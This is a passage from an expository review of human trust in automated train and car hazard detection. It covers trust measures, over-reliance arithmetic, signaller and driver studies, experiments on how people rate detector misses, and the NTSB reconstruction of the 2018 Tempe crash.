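Eye tracking lets researchers estimate trust without questioning the driver. The tracker continuously records where a driver looks, and a driver who trusts the detector less will presumably check the track more often. But drivers whose rule book requires them to watch the track will do so whatever they think of the detector, and someone who is looking at the track may be daydreaming. *Trust in automated vehicles*, which offers a framework for comparing trust measures, treats construct validity (whether a measure captures what it is meant to)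 as the main criterion. Gaze is a fairly direct measure of attention, but researchers have to infer trust from it.

Interventions are the most direct evidence of reliance, because a log can show each time the supervisor braked or overrode the system. However, the log doesn't show why they intervened. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability all affect whether people act on their intentions. Logs also provide little information about the long stretches when nothing happens, because a driver who has checked the track and agrees that it is empty leaves the same record as one who has fallen asleep.

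Take-over time is how long a person needs to brake or take control after a failure or a request. It matters for safety because stepping in too late may be no better than not stepping in, but it is a weak measure of trust. In the cube experiments, train drivers' reaction times varied widely with the cube and the speed, even though the drivers had no automation to trust. To attribute a slow take-over to trust, a researcher would have to present the same obstacle at the same distance to every driver. Time measured from a warning shows how fast someone responds to warnings. When the system misses an obstacle, it gives no warning, so researchers have to measure from the moment the obstacle becomes visible.

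Researchers measure willingness to continue by asking people, after a drive or a mistake, whether they would let the system carry on. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of AI explanations, asked "Would you trust the system to make similar judgments?" and combined the answers with two behavioural measures, whether participants flagged errors and whether they agreed with the system's verdict. The question measures intention, which can differ from both attitude and behaviour. Saying yes also has no consequences in an experiment, and a driver at work may have no choice about continuing to use the system.

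The lack of real danger affects every measure taken in a laboratory. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found some risk in 78 percent of the user studies they reviewed, but it was mostly the risk of losing points or a bonus payment. Only one study used an inherently risky task, taking apart vehicle batteries for recycling.

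### A supervisor's score over 100 encounters

Interventions are much more informative when someone also records whether the detector was right. Suppose a supervisor goes through 100 encounters, and the detector is right in 90 and wrong in 10.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor lets it act | 88 | 6 | 94 |
| Supervisor steps in | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

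The supervisor makes the correct decision in 88 + 4 = 92 encounters, or 92 percent. Someone who never steps in would score 90 percent. But the supervisor lets the detector act in 6 of the 10 encounters in which it is wrong, an over-reliance rate of 60 percent. The supervisor overrides it in 2 of the 90 encounters in which it is right, an under-reliance rate of about 2 percent.

The totals are just as misleading. The supervisor relies on the detector 94 percent of the time, and the detector is right 90 percent of the time, so a researcher who compared only these figures would conclude that trust closely matches reliability.

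A more cautious supervisor might step in for 9 of the 10 errors and needlessly in 15 of the other 90 encounters. This supervisor makes the correct decision in 75 + 9 = 84 percent of encounters, a lower percentage than the sleeper, but leaves only one error uncorrected. Which supervisor a railway should prefer depends on how bad a needless stop is compared with an uncorrected error, but the percentage of correct decisions treats them as equally bad.

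If p is the share of encounters in which the detector is right, u the rate of under-reliance and o the rate of over-reliance, the share of correct decisions is p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o). Over-reliance lowers this score only in proportion to 1 − p, so the better the detector, the less the score depends on whether the supervisor catches its errors. With a detector that is right 99.9 percent of the time, a supervisor who catches every error scores only 0.1 percentage points higher than one who catches none, provided neither steps in needlessly.

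Measuring over-reliance separately for false alarms and misses also helps. If eight of the ten errors were false alarms and two were misses, the supervisor might have overruled four false alarms and let both misses pass. Over-reliance would still be 60 percent overall, but it would be 100 percent for misses, the errors that can kill someone. This pattern is plausible because a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss.

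Ten errors are also too few for a precise estimate. If each is an independent trial, over-reliance on 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent (95 percent confidence interval). A detector that errs once in 1,000 encounters would produce only about ten errors in 10,000 encounters. Researchers therefore have to stage errors far more often than they would occur in service, which may change how closely people watch.

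Even a complete table doesn't show why the supervisor let six errors pass. They may have trusted the detector too much, failed to see the obstacle themselves, or noticed it too late to act. A researcher has to ask the supervisor which of these happened, because only the first is overtrust.

### British signallers and automatic route setting

Two studies measured how much railway staff trust automation. They show how well these methods work with people who know the job, although neither study tested AI vision.

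Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed British signallers working with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), software that had been in use on parts of the network for decades. ARS sets routes for trains from the timetable and determines which train goes first when some are late. It doesn't show in advance which route it will set. Signallers can let ARS set the routes, set one themselves before it does, or switch it off for a section of track.

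The researchers made 24 observations of 90 minutes each at eight workstations in four signalling centres, always from 4:30 to 6 pm so that traffic on each workstation would be similar. Every five seconds, an observer noted what the signaller was doing. The 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of ARS, then rated 19 statements on a five-point scale.

On average, the signallers spent 48 percent of their time only monitoring, 9 percent intervening and 22 percent on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. The share of time spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 percent across individuals. Most of the observations took place on days without problems.

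To link behaviour with trust, Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who had worked at the same workstation, grouping them by low, medium or high intervention. Those who intervened little agreed more that they trusted ARS, understood how it works and why it makes its decisions, and could rely on it to function as it should. They also agreed more that it gives information about its planned actions. The groups did not differ on how competent they thought ARS was. Understanding separated the groups most clearly, whereas laboratory studies usually find competence and reliability most important.

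One possible explanation is that the signallers all used the same software and had years to learn how good it was. Laboratory participants start with no experience, and researchers often vary the reliability on purpose. Balfe and colleagues suggest another explanation, the signallers' rigorous training. Either way, an experienced train driver supervising a detector may be more like the signallers than like a student in a laboratory.

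The evidence for this is only suggestive. The comparison of low and high intervention involved just 13 people. The study tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity, making 57 comparisons. It found nine significant results, when about three would be expected by chance alone. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, although both days were trouble-free and at the same workstation, so a single 90-minute observation may not show a person's usual behaviour.

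Monitoring was unrelated to any of the trust statements, and signallers who distrusted the software did not noticeably watch it more. Gaze may therefore be a poor measure of trust. However, the observer judged monitoring from posture, and an eye tracker might have found a difference.

The ratings also show why a question about overall trust is not enough. The signallers' average answer to "I trust ARS" was neutral, but all of them agreed that it performs well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed that it does so during disruption. Their trust was fairly specific to the situation, which the overall rating did not reflect. The study cannot show whether they were right, because nobody assessed whether each intervention improved on what ARS would have done, so the signallers who rarely intervened may have been better calibrated or merely more trusting.

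### A day with automated trains in Utrecht

Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues (2026) measured trust before and after people worked with automated trains in a simulation. Their report, *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, is deliverable D32.4 of the research programme Europe's Rail. The simulation ran at a facility of ProRail, the Dutch rail infrastructure manager, and covered the line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, including Schiphol Airport. The 26 participants were 7 train drivers, 13 traffic controllers (who set routes) and 6 network controllers (who reschedule and cancel trains).

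Each team worked through a delay scenario and a disruption scenario with ordinary trains, then repeated both with all trains running at GoA2. Before the first session and after the last, participants rated five statements from a published trust scale. The average rating fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. If trust had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 22 (p = 0.045).

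The traffic management software in the simulation could not yet detect or resolve conflicts between trains, and the controllers reported more work with automated trains than without. The small fall in trust improved calibration if the system deserved less trust than they had given it in the morning, but worsened it if they were blaming the automation for faults in the simulator. Technical problems interrupted some runs, so Lo and colleagues did not analyse performance. They therefore had no measure of reliability to compare with their two measurements of trust, and could not tell which explanation was right.

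The design also leaves other explanations open. The automated trains always came last, and no group spent the day without them, so tiredness may have lowered the ratings. The drivers were test drivers who had tried other versions of the software before, and each had only about an hour with this one. The simulation included delays, a police operation and a faulty switch, but no emergencies, and drivers did not have to decide whether to trust a detector's report of a person on the track.

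In the discussions afterwards, some drivers asked for a display showing what the automation was about to do, such as brake. They expected to remain responsible for the train and feared being blamed for the automation's errors. British signallers who found ARS easier to understand also trusted it more, so two quite different studies suggest that operators need to understand what the automation is doing.

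### Is a trust rating worth collecting?

Critics object that researchers often draw conclusions about calibration from one overall rating that has no connection to what the system did. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in Britain. Each judged 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. The AI did better in some of the five sets of predictions than in others. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, then filled in a 30-item questionnaire about the system as a whole.

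The set people had seen explained 6.4 percent of the variation in their ratings of individual predictions but only 0.2 percent of the variation in the final questionnaire, so the overall rating was almost unaffected by how well the AI had performed. A driver's overall rating after a week with an obstacle detector could be similarly insensitive, although lay people who spend half an hour on an online task are a poor model for drivers. Rating each case does not fully solve the problem, because participants may not have distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy. They rated the three separately, but the ratings were closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93).

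Another complaint is that researchers treat trust and reliance as the same thing. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that studies have used how often people follow the AI's advice to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. They also argue that calibration only makes sense where somebody can establish the right answer. This is mostly possible for obstacle detection, since a person is either on the track or not. The right answer is less clear when a person at the platform edge may or may not step off.

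Those who defend the scales can cite Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. If trust is an attitude and reliance also depends on workload and self-confidence, the two should sometimes diverge, so failing to predict behaviour does not make a questionnaire invalid. Behaviour alone is also ambiguous. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that one person may rely on a system they consider trustworthy and another on a system they don't, and their decisions would look identical. But the same paper acknowledges that many questionnaires mix questions about attitude with questions about intention.

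Studies differ on how closely ratings match behaviour. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes the link as generally positive but widely varying in strength, and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some studies that found a strong relationship and others that found large differences.

The defence is partly convincing, because ratings can show what a supervisor thinks when there is no need to intervene, which is most of the time on a railway. But the objection to using a single overall rating remains, because calibration is a relation between trust and reliability, and a rating measures only trust. Researchers could measure both by showing drivers recorded scenes in sunshine, darkness and fog, asking how likely the detector was to report the person in each, and comparing the answers with what it reported.

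## How do people judge a detector from the mistakes they see?

Supervisors rarely know a detector's miss rate. They have to judge how well it performs overall from the mistakes they have seen it make. A safety assessor watching recordings is in much the same position, but can pause them to look for people the detector missed.

*How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments in which lay people in Dresden judged a detector from its mistakes. They rated it mainly by how much danger the missed person seemed to be in, although they had been told in an instruction video that the detector could not assess danger.

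### Rating a simulated detector from 0 to 100

Each experiment had 33 new participants, who went through 48 sequences of ten still images. The images showed between 1 and 15 people near railway tracks. Most came from a shunting yard where people crossed the tracks, lay on them or stood in groups, and the rest came from public stations. A red ellipse covered each person the AI had supposedly detected. There was no AI, and Müller placed the ellipses by hand and could therefore choose exactly which people went undetected.

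The video explained that the detector's only task was to find people, and that it could not judge risks such as someone stepping onto the track. Participants saw each original image beside the marked one and answered "How well has the AI done its job?" on a slider from 0 to 100. After ten images, they watched the sequence again, rated it as a whole and wrote down their reasons.

In a third of the sequences, the detector found everyone. In another third, it missed people who were hard to see because they were tiny, faint, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. The remaining third differed between the experiments. Scenes of the same kind appeared in all three conditions, and Müller rotated them between participants. The table gives the mean ratings for whole sequences.

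| | Everyone detected | Hard-to-see miss | Third condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 95.0 | 66.2 | 53.9 (obvious miss) |
| Experiment 2 | 95.1 | 65.3 | 78.8 (false alarm) |
| Experiment 3 | 95.8 | 71.5 | 65.1 (hard-to-see miss and false alarm) |

In Experiment 1, participants rated the detector 28.8 points lower when it missed someone who was hard to see, and a further 12.3 points lower when it missed someone in plain view. They therefore made only a small allowance for difficulty. Even when the missed person was barely visible, they rated the detector at about 70.

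Earlier work also found that mistakes on easy targets reduce trust more. Müller cites Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), who varied whether an automated aid for finding targets failed on easy or difficult ones. People distrusted the aid and underestimated its reliability when it failed on targets they found easy themselves. They seem to judge what a machine can see by what they can see. A colleague who overlooks a person standing in the open will probably overlook a half-hidden one too, but this inference is less safe with neural networks. The detector on the Potsdam tram sometimes lost objects close to the vehicle, which a human would find the easiest to see.

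Visibility may not account for all of the 12.3 points, though. People who were hard to see were often far away at the start of a sequence, so the detector just found them late. In the obvious misses, it often lost someone it had already found. About 13 percent of the written explanations in Experiment 1 mentioned such losses or fluctuations, so participants may have marked the detector down for being erratic.

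Most participants seem to have started from full marks and deducted points for mistakes, so a detector that found fifteen people scored no higher than one that found a single person. Some praised the detector in writing for finding people they could not see themselves, but they could not rate it above full marks. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey similarly found that the failures of a fault-diagnosis aid affected trust more strongly than its correct recommendations did. A driver's opinion of a detector may likewise depend more on one bad miss than on weeks of correct detections.

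### Where the missed person stood

The position of the missed person affected the ratings more than anything else Müller varied. The table shows the mean ratings for hard-to-see misses. A person is in the train's path if the train would hit them when passing. Distances are measured from the train.

| Position of the missed person | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the path, under 40 m | 36.3 | 38.3 | 44.8 |
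| In the path, 40 to 80 m | 56.9 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| In the path, over 80 m | 62.3 | 56.6 | 67.7 |
| Outside the path, under 40 m | 68.6 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
| Outside the path, 40 to 80 m | 76.5 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Outside the path, over 80 m | 81.9 | 80.1 | 84.9 |

The ratings rise from top to bottom by 45.6 points in Experiment 1, 41.8 in Experiment 2 and 40.1 in Experiment 3. Three separate groups produced nearly the same order, so the effect is unlikely to be a fluke, although all three saw the same small set of scenes.

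Participants may even have given more weight to danger than to how hard the person was to see. When the missed person was in the path and close to the train, participants in Experiment 1 gave hard-to-see misses 36.3 and obvious ones 44.9. If they had mainly considered visibility, the hard-to-see misses should have scored higher. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison rests on few sequences and the missed people differed in more than visibility.

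Participants' written explanations were consistent with their ratings. In Experiment 1, they mentioned the person's distance from the train in 15.2 percent of explanations, whether the person was on the track in 13.7 percent, and what the person might do next in only 0.9 percent.

### How long, how many people, and which question

Participants hardly distinguished between a detector that lost a person for part of a sequence and one that never found them. In Experiment 1, the mean rating was 68.9 when the detector missed someone in two of the ten images and 55.5 when it missed them in three. The rating then stayed level, and was 57.8 when the detector missed them in all ten. The other two experiments showed much the same pattern.

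The difference between three images and ten is large for a train. Tracking software can often bridge a short gap in detection, but it has nothing to track if the detector never finds the person. In fairness to the participants, the time between images varied between sequences, so three images did not represent a fixed length of time.

They were also more lenient when other people were present. For hard-to-see misses in Experiment 1, the rating was 57.4 with one person in the scene, 72.6 with two to four and 75.9 with five to seven. It dropped to 58.7 with eight or more, probably because the large groups in these images were more often in danger. Whether leniency makes sense depends on where the people are. If seven people are crossing the track together, detecting six is enough to make the train brake. But if six are waiting on a platform and the seventh is on the track, detecting those six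 does not protect the seventh.

Ratings also depended on how Müller asked for them. For obvious misses in Experiment 1, the ten ratings of single images averaged 69.0, but the rating of the whole sequence was 53.9. For hard-to-see misses, the figures were 74.5 and 66.2. When the detector found everyone, they were practically the same.

A few bad images have only a limited effect on an average rating. If someone gives eight images 95 points each and the other two 30, the average is still 82, even though the detector lost a person twice. People who judge the sequence as a whole apparently give the two bad images more weight. However, participants always rated the single images first and then watched the sequence a second time, so seeing each mistake twice may also have made them harsher.

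### Why false alarms got milder ratings

Experiment 2 replaced the obvious misses with false alarms. The detector marked every person correctly but also marked one object, such as a safety vest, a poster with people on it or a piece of railway equipment. Participants gave these sequences 78.8, compared with 65.3 for hard-to-see misses. (The journal's table for this experiment mostly repeats the numbers from Experiment 1, apparently by mistake, but the table in the preprint by Müller agrees with the text.)

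Much of this gap was due to where the mistakes appeared. Only two of the 48 sequences contained a falsely marked object in the train's path, while many of the missed people were in it. When Müller compared only mistakes outside the path, misses scored lower than false alarms within 40 metres of the train (68.5 against 77.8), but not significantly lower further away. Because so few sequences had a false alarm in the path, the experiment provides little evidence about this kind, which is the most disruptive in service because it makes the train brake unnecessarily.

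In Experiment 3, participants gave sequences with both a miss and a false alarm 65.1 points, only 6.4 fewer than sequences with a miss alone. In Experiment 2, a false alarm alone had lowered the rating by 16.3 points, so false alarms seem to matter less once a miss has already lowered the rating. An assessor's single overall mark might therefore barely reflect the false alarms of a detector that also misses people.

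Müller found no evidence that the other mistakes in an experiment affected how people rated a miss, but the averages leave some doubt. The same hard-to-see misses scored 71.5 in Experiment 3 and 65.3 in Experiment 2, where the third condition was milder. A t-test calculated from the reported means and standard deviations suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 40. This is one of several possible comparisons, so the evidence is weak, but if the effect is real, a detector's rating depends partly on what else the assessor has just seen.

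### False alarms do more harm in the cab

The mild ratings for false alarms seem to contradict earlier studies, which according to Müller often found that false alarms harm performance and trust more than misses do. One likely reason is that most of those studies used difficult detection tasks, in which people could not easily see every mistake. Müller's participants had the original image next to the marked one, so they could see whom the detector had missed. Drivers in the cab are likely to form their opinion of a detector largely from its false alarms, because every false alarm interrupts their work, while a miss can pass unnoticed.

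Alarm researchers also measure what people do next, which a rating cannot show. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is the tendency to do what an alarm calls for. Reliance, in their narrower use of the word, is the tendency to do nothing as long as there is no alarm. A driver who brakes at a warning is complying, and one who looks down at the timetable because the detector is silent is relying on it.

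Ideally, drivers would base their response to an alarm on the share of alarms that are real, and their reliance on silence on how often the track is clear when the detector is silent. In the earlier example, only about 1 percent of alarms were real, but the detector would miss an obstacle only once in 10 million km. A driver who knew both figures would doubt the alarms but have good reason to rely on the silence.

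In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that misses reduced only people's reliance on a detector's silence, while false alarms reduced both that reliance and their compliance with its alarms. A driver annoyed by false alarms may respond more slowly to a real one, and may also watch the track more closely because the whole system now seems poor. The extra watching is useful, but it removes part of the benefit that the railway hoped to get from the detector.

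The size of these effects on a railway is unknown. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested aids that monitored the condition of a simulated drone while its pilot flew the mission and searched the ground. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60 percent reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The results were consistent with the distinction between compliance and reliance. However, a railway is unlikely to install such an unreliable detector, and a driver who meets a false alarm once a week may react differently from a pilot whose aid is wrong four times in ten.

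### Were the raters judging the wrong thing?

Müller attributes the effect of position to participants judging whether the software would prevent a collision, when their task was to judge whether it found people. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, call this substitution, the tendency to replace a complicated question with a simpler one.

This would be a serious error for an assessor. If a detector that does not take the track into account misses someone crouching beside it, it will probably also miss the same person crouching on the track in similar surroundings. Both misses are therefore about equally good evidence that it detects crouching people poorly. Yet by the averages in Experiment 1, a miss within 40 metres would score about 69 if the person was beside the track and 36 if they were on it. An assessor who judged like this would give too little weight to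 harmless misses, which can reveal a weakness before anybody gets hurt.

The participants' judgments can also be defended. The question on the screen was how well the AI had done "its job", and on a train they could naturally take that to mean avoiding hitting people. Safety engineers weigh failures by their consequences as well as their frequency, and by that standard a miss on the track should count for far more. Müller also suggests that AI developers might try to imitate this link between seeing and judging danger, instead of treating it only as a human shortcoming.

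If participants were weighing consequences, though, they did so roughly. In Experiment 1, a miss outside the path and more than 80 metres away still lowered the rating by 13 points, although it endangered nobody at that moment. Participants gave the lowest ratings to misses within 40 metres, but a train on a fast line needs far more distance than that to stop, so the misses that decide the outcome there happen much further away. The ratings suit a shunting yard, where trains are slow and most of the scenes were set, better than a main line.

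Müller and Klausing's own experiment makes substitution more plausible. This time, the simulated AI had to judge danger, and 59 lay participants saw photographs of trespassers that it had classified as dangerous or not dangerous. Beside each photograph were five others that the AI had supposedly treated as similar. If all five showed the same background, for example, this suggested that the AI was relying on the background and might fail when it changed.

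Participants gave higher ratings when the five images matched in the person's distance from the track (60.1) than when distance varied (48.5). They also preferred images that matched in the direction the person was facing and in what the person was doing. Matching the background made no significant difference (55.0 against 53.6), even though the instructions included a warning that too much similarity could be a bad sign. Only 5 of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones.

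One explanation is that participants considered which features make a scene dangerous and ignored the background because it was not one of them. They would then have been judging the scene rather than what the AI had learned from it, much as in the person-detection experiments. Earlier results in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) are consistent with this explanation. When the AI matched a picture of someone walking on the tracks with images of people doing various things there, participants rated it lower. They rated it just as low when every matching image showed the same wrong action.

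Either explanation could account for the results of Müller's three experiments, because the on-screen question allowed for both. Separate questions about whether the detector had found everyone and how dangerous its mistakes were would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### What train drivers take into account

Train drivers judge danger by much more than position. For *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt interviewed 33 drivers with 1 to 45 years of experience. The drivers rated the danger in 15 photographs taken from the front of a train on a scale from 1 to 10, explained each rating, and described what would make the situation more or less dangerous. Müller and Schmidt sorted the resulting 11,741 statements into categories, and about 40 percent were about people.

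| What the statement about a person concerned | Share of all statements |
|---|---|
| Who they are, for example a child or a track worker | 9.6% |
| What they perceive, know or intend | 7.1% |
| Where they are | 6.9% |
| Whether and in which direction they are moving | 5.9% |
| What they are doing | 5.2% |
| Posture, clothing and other physical features | 4.9% |

Drivers thus talked about people's mental states slightly more often than about where people were. They considered what track workers knew, and took a raised hand to mean that a worker had seen the train and would stay clear. With other people, they thought more about emotions and intentions. A hood in the rain suggested that someone might not notice the train, whereas a hood in bright sunshine made some drivers think of suicide. Another 13.6 percent of the statements concerned the operation of the train, especially its speed.

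Simple rules based on position or number don't explain these judgements. The photograph with the most people showed a suburban platform and had the lowest average danger rating, 1.9. Some drivers worried less about a car already on a level crossing than about one still approaching it, because the first would be gone by the time the train arrived. An empty-looking scene with a pram on the track scored 8.0, nearly as high as a fallen tree at 8.1. "Where there's a pram, there's a mother," explained one driver, who expected her to run after it.

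Drivers may therefore be dissatisfied with a detector that makes no mistakes. If it warns about every passenger waiting on a platform, each detection is correct, but the driver may experience the warnings as false alarms and respond to them less. Similarly, a person detector that ignores the pram works as its developers intended, but a driver would probably call that a dangerous miss. Some of Müller's lay participants also wanted prams to count as people, because there might be a child inside.

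The percentages depend heavily on the choice of photographs, since more pictures of people would have produced more statements about people. Drivers may also mention something because it is easy to describe, and leave out speed because it always matters. Asking what would make a scene more dangerous invited speculation. Above all, nobody checked whether the drivers' guesses about intentions were right, or whether drivers make such guesses in the few seconds they have at speed. The interviews show what experienced drivers consider relevant, but not whether they predict collisions better than someone who looks only at position.

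### Judging a detector in a safety audit

Müller's participants were not professional assessors. Software experts might judge the detector more strictly by what it was built to do, while railway experts might give danger even more weight. Müller doubts that training would remove such biases, because decades of research show that it often fails to. The simulated detector also made a mistake in two out of three sequences, far more often than a real one should. The exact scores are therefore of little use for a real audit, but the effect of position was so large and consistent that an audit should guard against it.

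The simplest precaution is to record the detector's misses before judging how much they matter, since an overall impression mixes the two. Assessors could first list every person the detector missed, wherever that person was, along with the distance, posture and lighting. The railway could then weight the misses by their likely consequences, using a rule it has set in advance for the speed and braking of its trains. The unweighted list would show what the detector is bad at, and the weighted total would show how much this matters on a particular line.

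Without this separation, the choice of test scenes can decide the result. Suppose an assessor watches ten sequences, and in each the detector misses one person who is hard to see. Based on the averages in Experiment 1, the detector would score about 82 if all ten people were outside the path and more than 80 metres away, and about 36 if they were all in the path within 40 metres. A supplier could raise the score considerably by submitting recordings from station platforms, without changing the detector.

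Müller also discusses whether assessors should rate single images or whole sequences. Rating single images shows more precisely when a detector fails, but takes far more time than rating whole sequences. Whole-sequence ratings were stricter in these experiments, and they seem better suited to trains, since a train brakes on the evidence of several images in a row. But assessors gave similar ratings when the detector lost a person in three images and when it never found the person, so assessors who rate whole sequences should still note how long each miss lasted.

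Müller suggests a scale with a neutral midpoint, or separate scales for strengths and weaknesses, so that a detector gets credit for difficult detections. False alarms also need a separate rating. In Experiment 3, they barely lowered the rating of a detector that also missed people, but in service they may lead a driver to ignore the detector.

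## Can a driver watch for failures that seldom come?

Unlike an assessor, a supervising driver has to catch the software's misses as they happen, perhaps after months without one. People watch less well for things that seldom happen, so the driver tends to become a weaker second layer of safety as the software improves.

### Why a better system gets a worse supervisor

Suppose a car's automation fails to react to a hazard once every 1,000 km, and the driver overlooks 5 percent of these failures. One failure then goes uncorrected every 20,000 km. New software fails only once every 10,000 km, but the driver has grown used to it and overlooks half of its failures. One failure still goes uncorrected every 20,000 km, so a tenfold improvement in the software has not made the car safer.

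This loss is limited. If the software failed only once every 50,000 km, the car would be safer with its driver asleep than the old car was with an alert driver. Weaker supervision is therefore not a reason to reject better software. But a manufacturer can't claim one uncorrected failure every 200,000 km by assuming that the driver will still miss only 5 percent of failures, as with the old software.

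The decline starts with a lack of experience of failures. A driver who covers 15,000 km a year would see about 15 failures with the old software and one or two with the new. If the car has handled 100 pedestrians without a mistake, the rule of three implies that its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, but the driver may feel sure that it is much lower. The driver also has little chance to learn what leads to a failure. *Driver Gaze Behaviour* (DeGuzman, 2019) describes 16 drivers who learned to recognise situations in which their automation would predictably fail. They changed how they monitored before these failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than for unpredictable ones. The study is small, but it suggests that drivers can direct their attention well when they know what to expect.

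Long stretches without events reduce vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute period. Overall, drivers supervising level 2 automation did about as well as those driving themselves. But the supervising drivers' performance fell more steeply as the drive went on, and they got worse at telling hazards from harmless events, a decline that a short test drive could easily fail to show.

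Drivers' attention also shifts, because a phone or a conversation becomes more attractive when checking the road has almost never made a difference. Accident investigators call it automation complacency when people check less because the system has worked so far.

Even a driver who is watching the road needs time to recognise a failure. Someone driving manually has reason to brake as soon as they see an obstacle, but a supervisor expects the car to brake and has to notice that it hasn't. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle 90 metres ahead. A driver who brakes after one second, at 7 m/s², stops about 7 metres short of the vehicle. A supervisor who waits one more second for the car to react, then brakes equally hard, hits the vehicle at about 61 km/h.

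### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all from Volvo Cars, tested whether keeping drivers' eyes on the road is enough to ensure they intervene when needed. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front left the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

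Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object (28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 39 percent). Reminders to supervise had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limitations and the driver's responsibilities prevented these crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers had the wrong expectations and, although they saw the object, did not understand that they had to act.

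The exact percentage may not carry over to public roads. It combines results for cars and garbage bags, and a driver might reasonably decide that a bag is harmless. On a test track, people may also assume that the researchers would not let them hit anything dangerous. The experiments measured only the response to a first failure, and drivers who have already experienced several may respond differently. Despite these limitations, it is not safe to assume that a driver who is looking at an obstacle will deal with it.

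Lee and colleagues found a similar gap between looking and acting in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each of the 48 participants drove through a town at 30 mph (48 km/h) four times, twice manually and twice supervising level 2 automation with their hands off the wheel. Pedestrians walked towards the road, and oncoming cars signalled a turn across the driver's path. A real hazard developed in half of these events; in the rest, the pedestrian stopped at the roadside or the car waited.

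Drivers looked at the real hazards about equally early in both modes, but they braked or steered later under automation. The table shows when they first did so, measured from the moment the situation became a real hazard.

| Hazard | Driving manually | Supervising automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
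| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 48 km/h, a car travels about 13 metres in one second, roughly its braking distance at 7 m/s². Drivers supervising the automation were also less likely to react to pedestrians who might have stepped out but didn't. According to the study's statistical model, a typical driver after dark had a 42 percent chance of braking or steering for such a pedestrian on the right when driving manually, but a 5 percent chance when supervising. For pedestrians on the left, the chances were 23 and 6 percent.

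These delays are surprising because participants knew that the automation could not detect any hazards. They also met an event about once a minute in drives of only nine minutes, so boredom and misplaced trust are both unlikely explanations. Having to take over from a machine may itself slow people down.

The instructions may also explain part of the difference. Participants had to keep the automation engaged as much as possible, which discouraged them from braking as a precaution. Steering by more than two degrees counted as a reaction, so some ordinary steering during manual driving may have counted too. Keeping the driver's hands on the wheel may help somewhat. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures, which trigger no alert, when their hands were on the wheel.

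### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Drivers in these experiments at least looked at the hazard. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night while its operator was looking down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigation agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

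The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software tracked her until the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
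| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, suppresses braking |
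| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, begins a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the woman was moving steadily across the road. If it classified an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it predicted that the object would follow the lane. It could predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it consistently classified her as a pedestrian. The sensors had detected something in the right place, but the software kept mispredicting where it was going.

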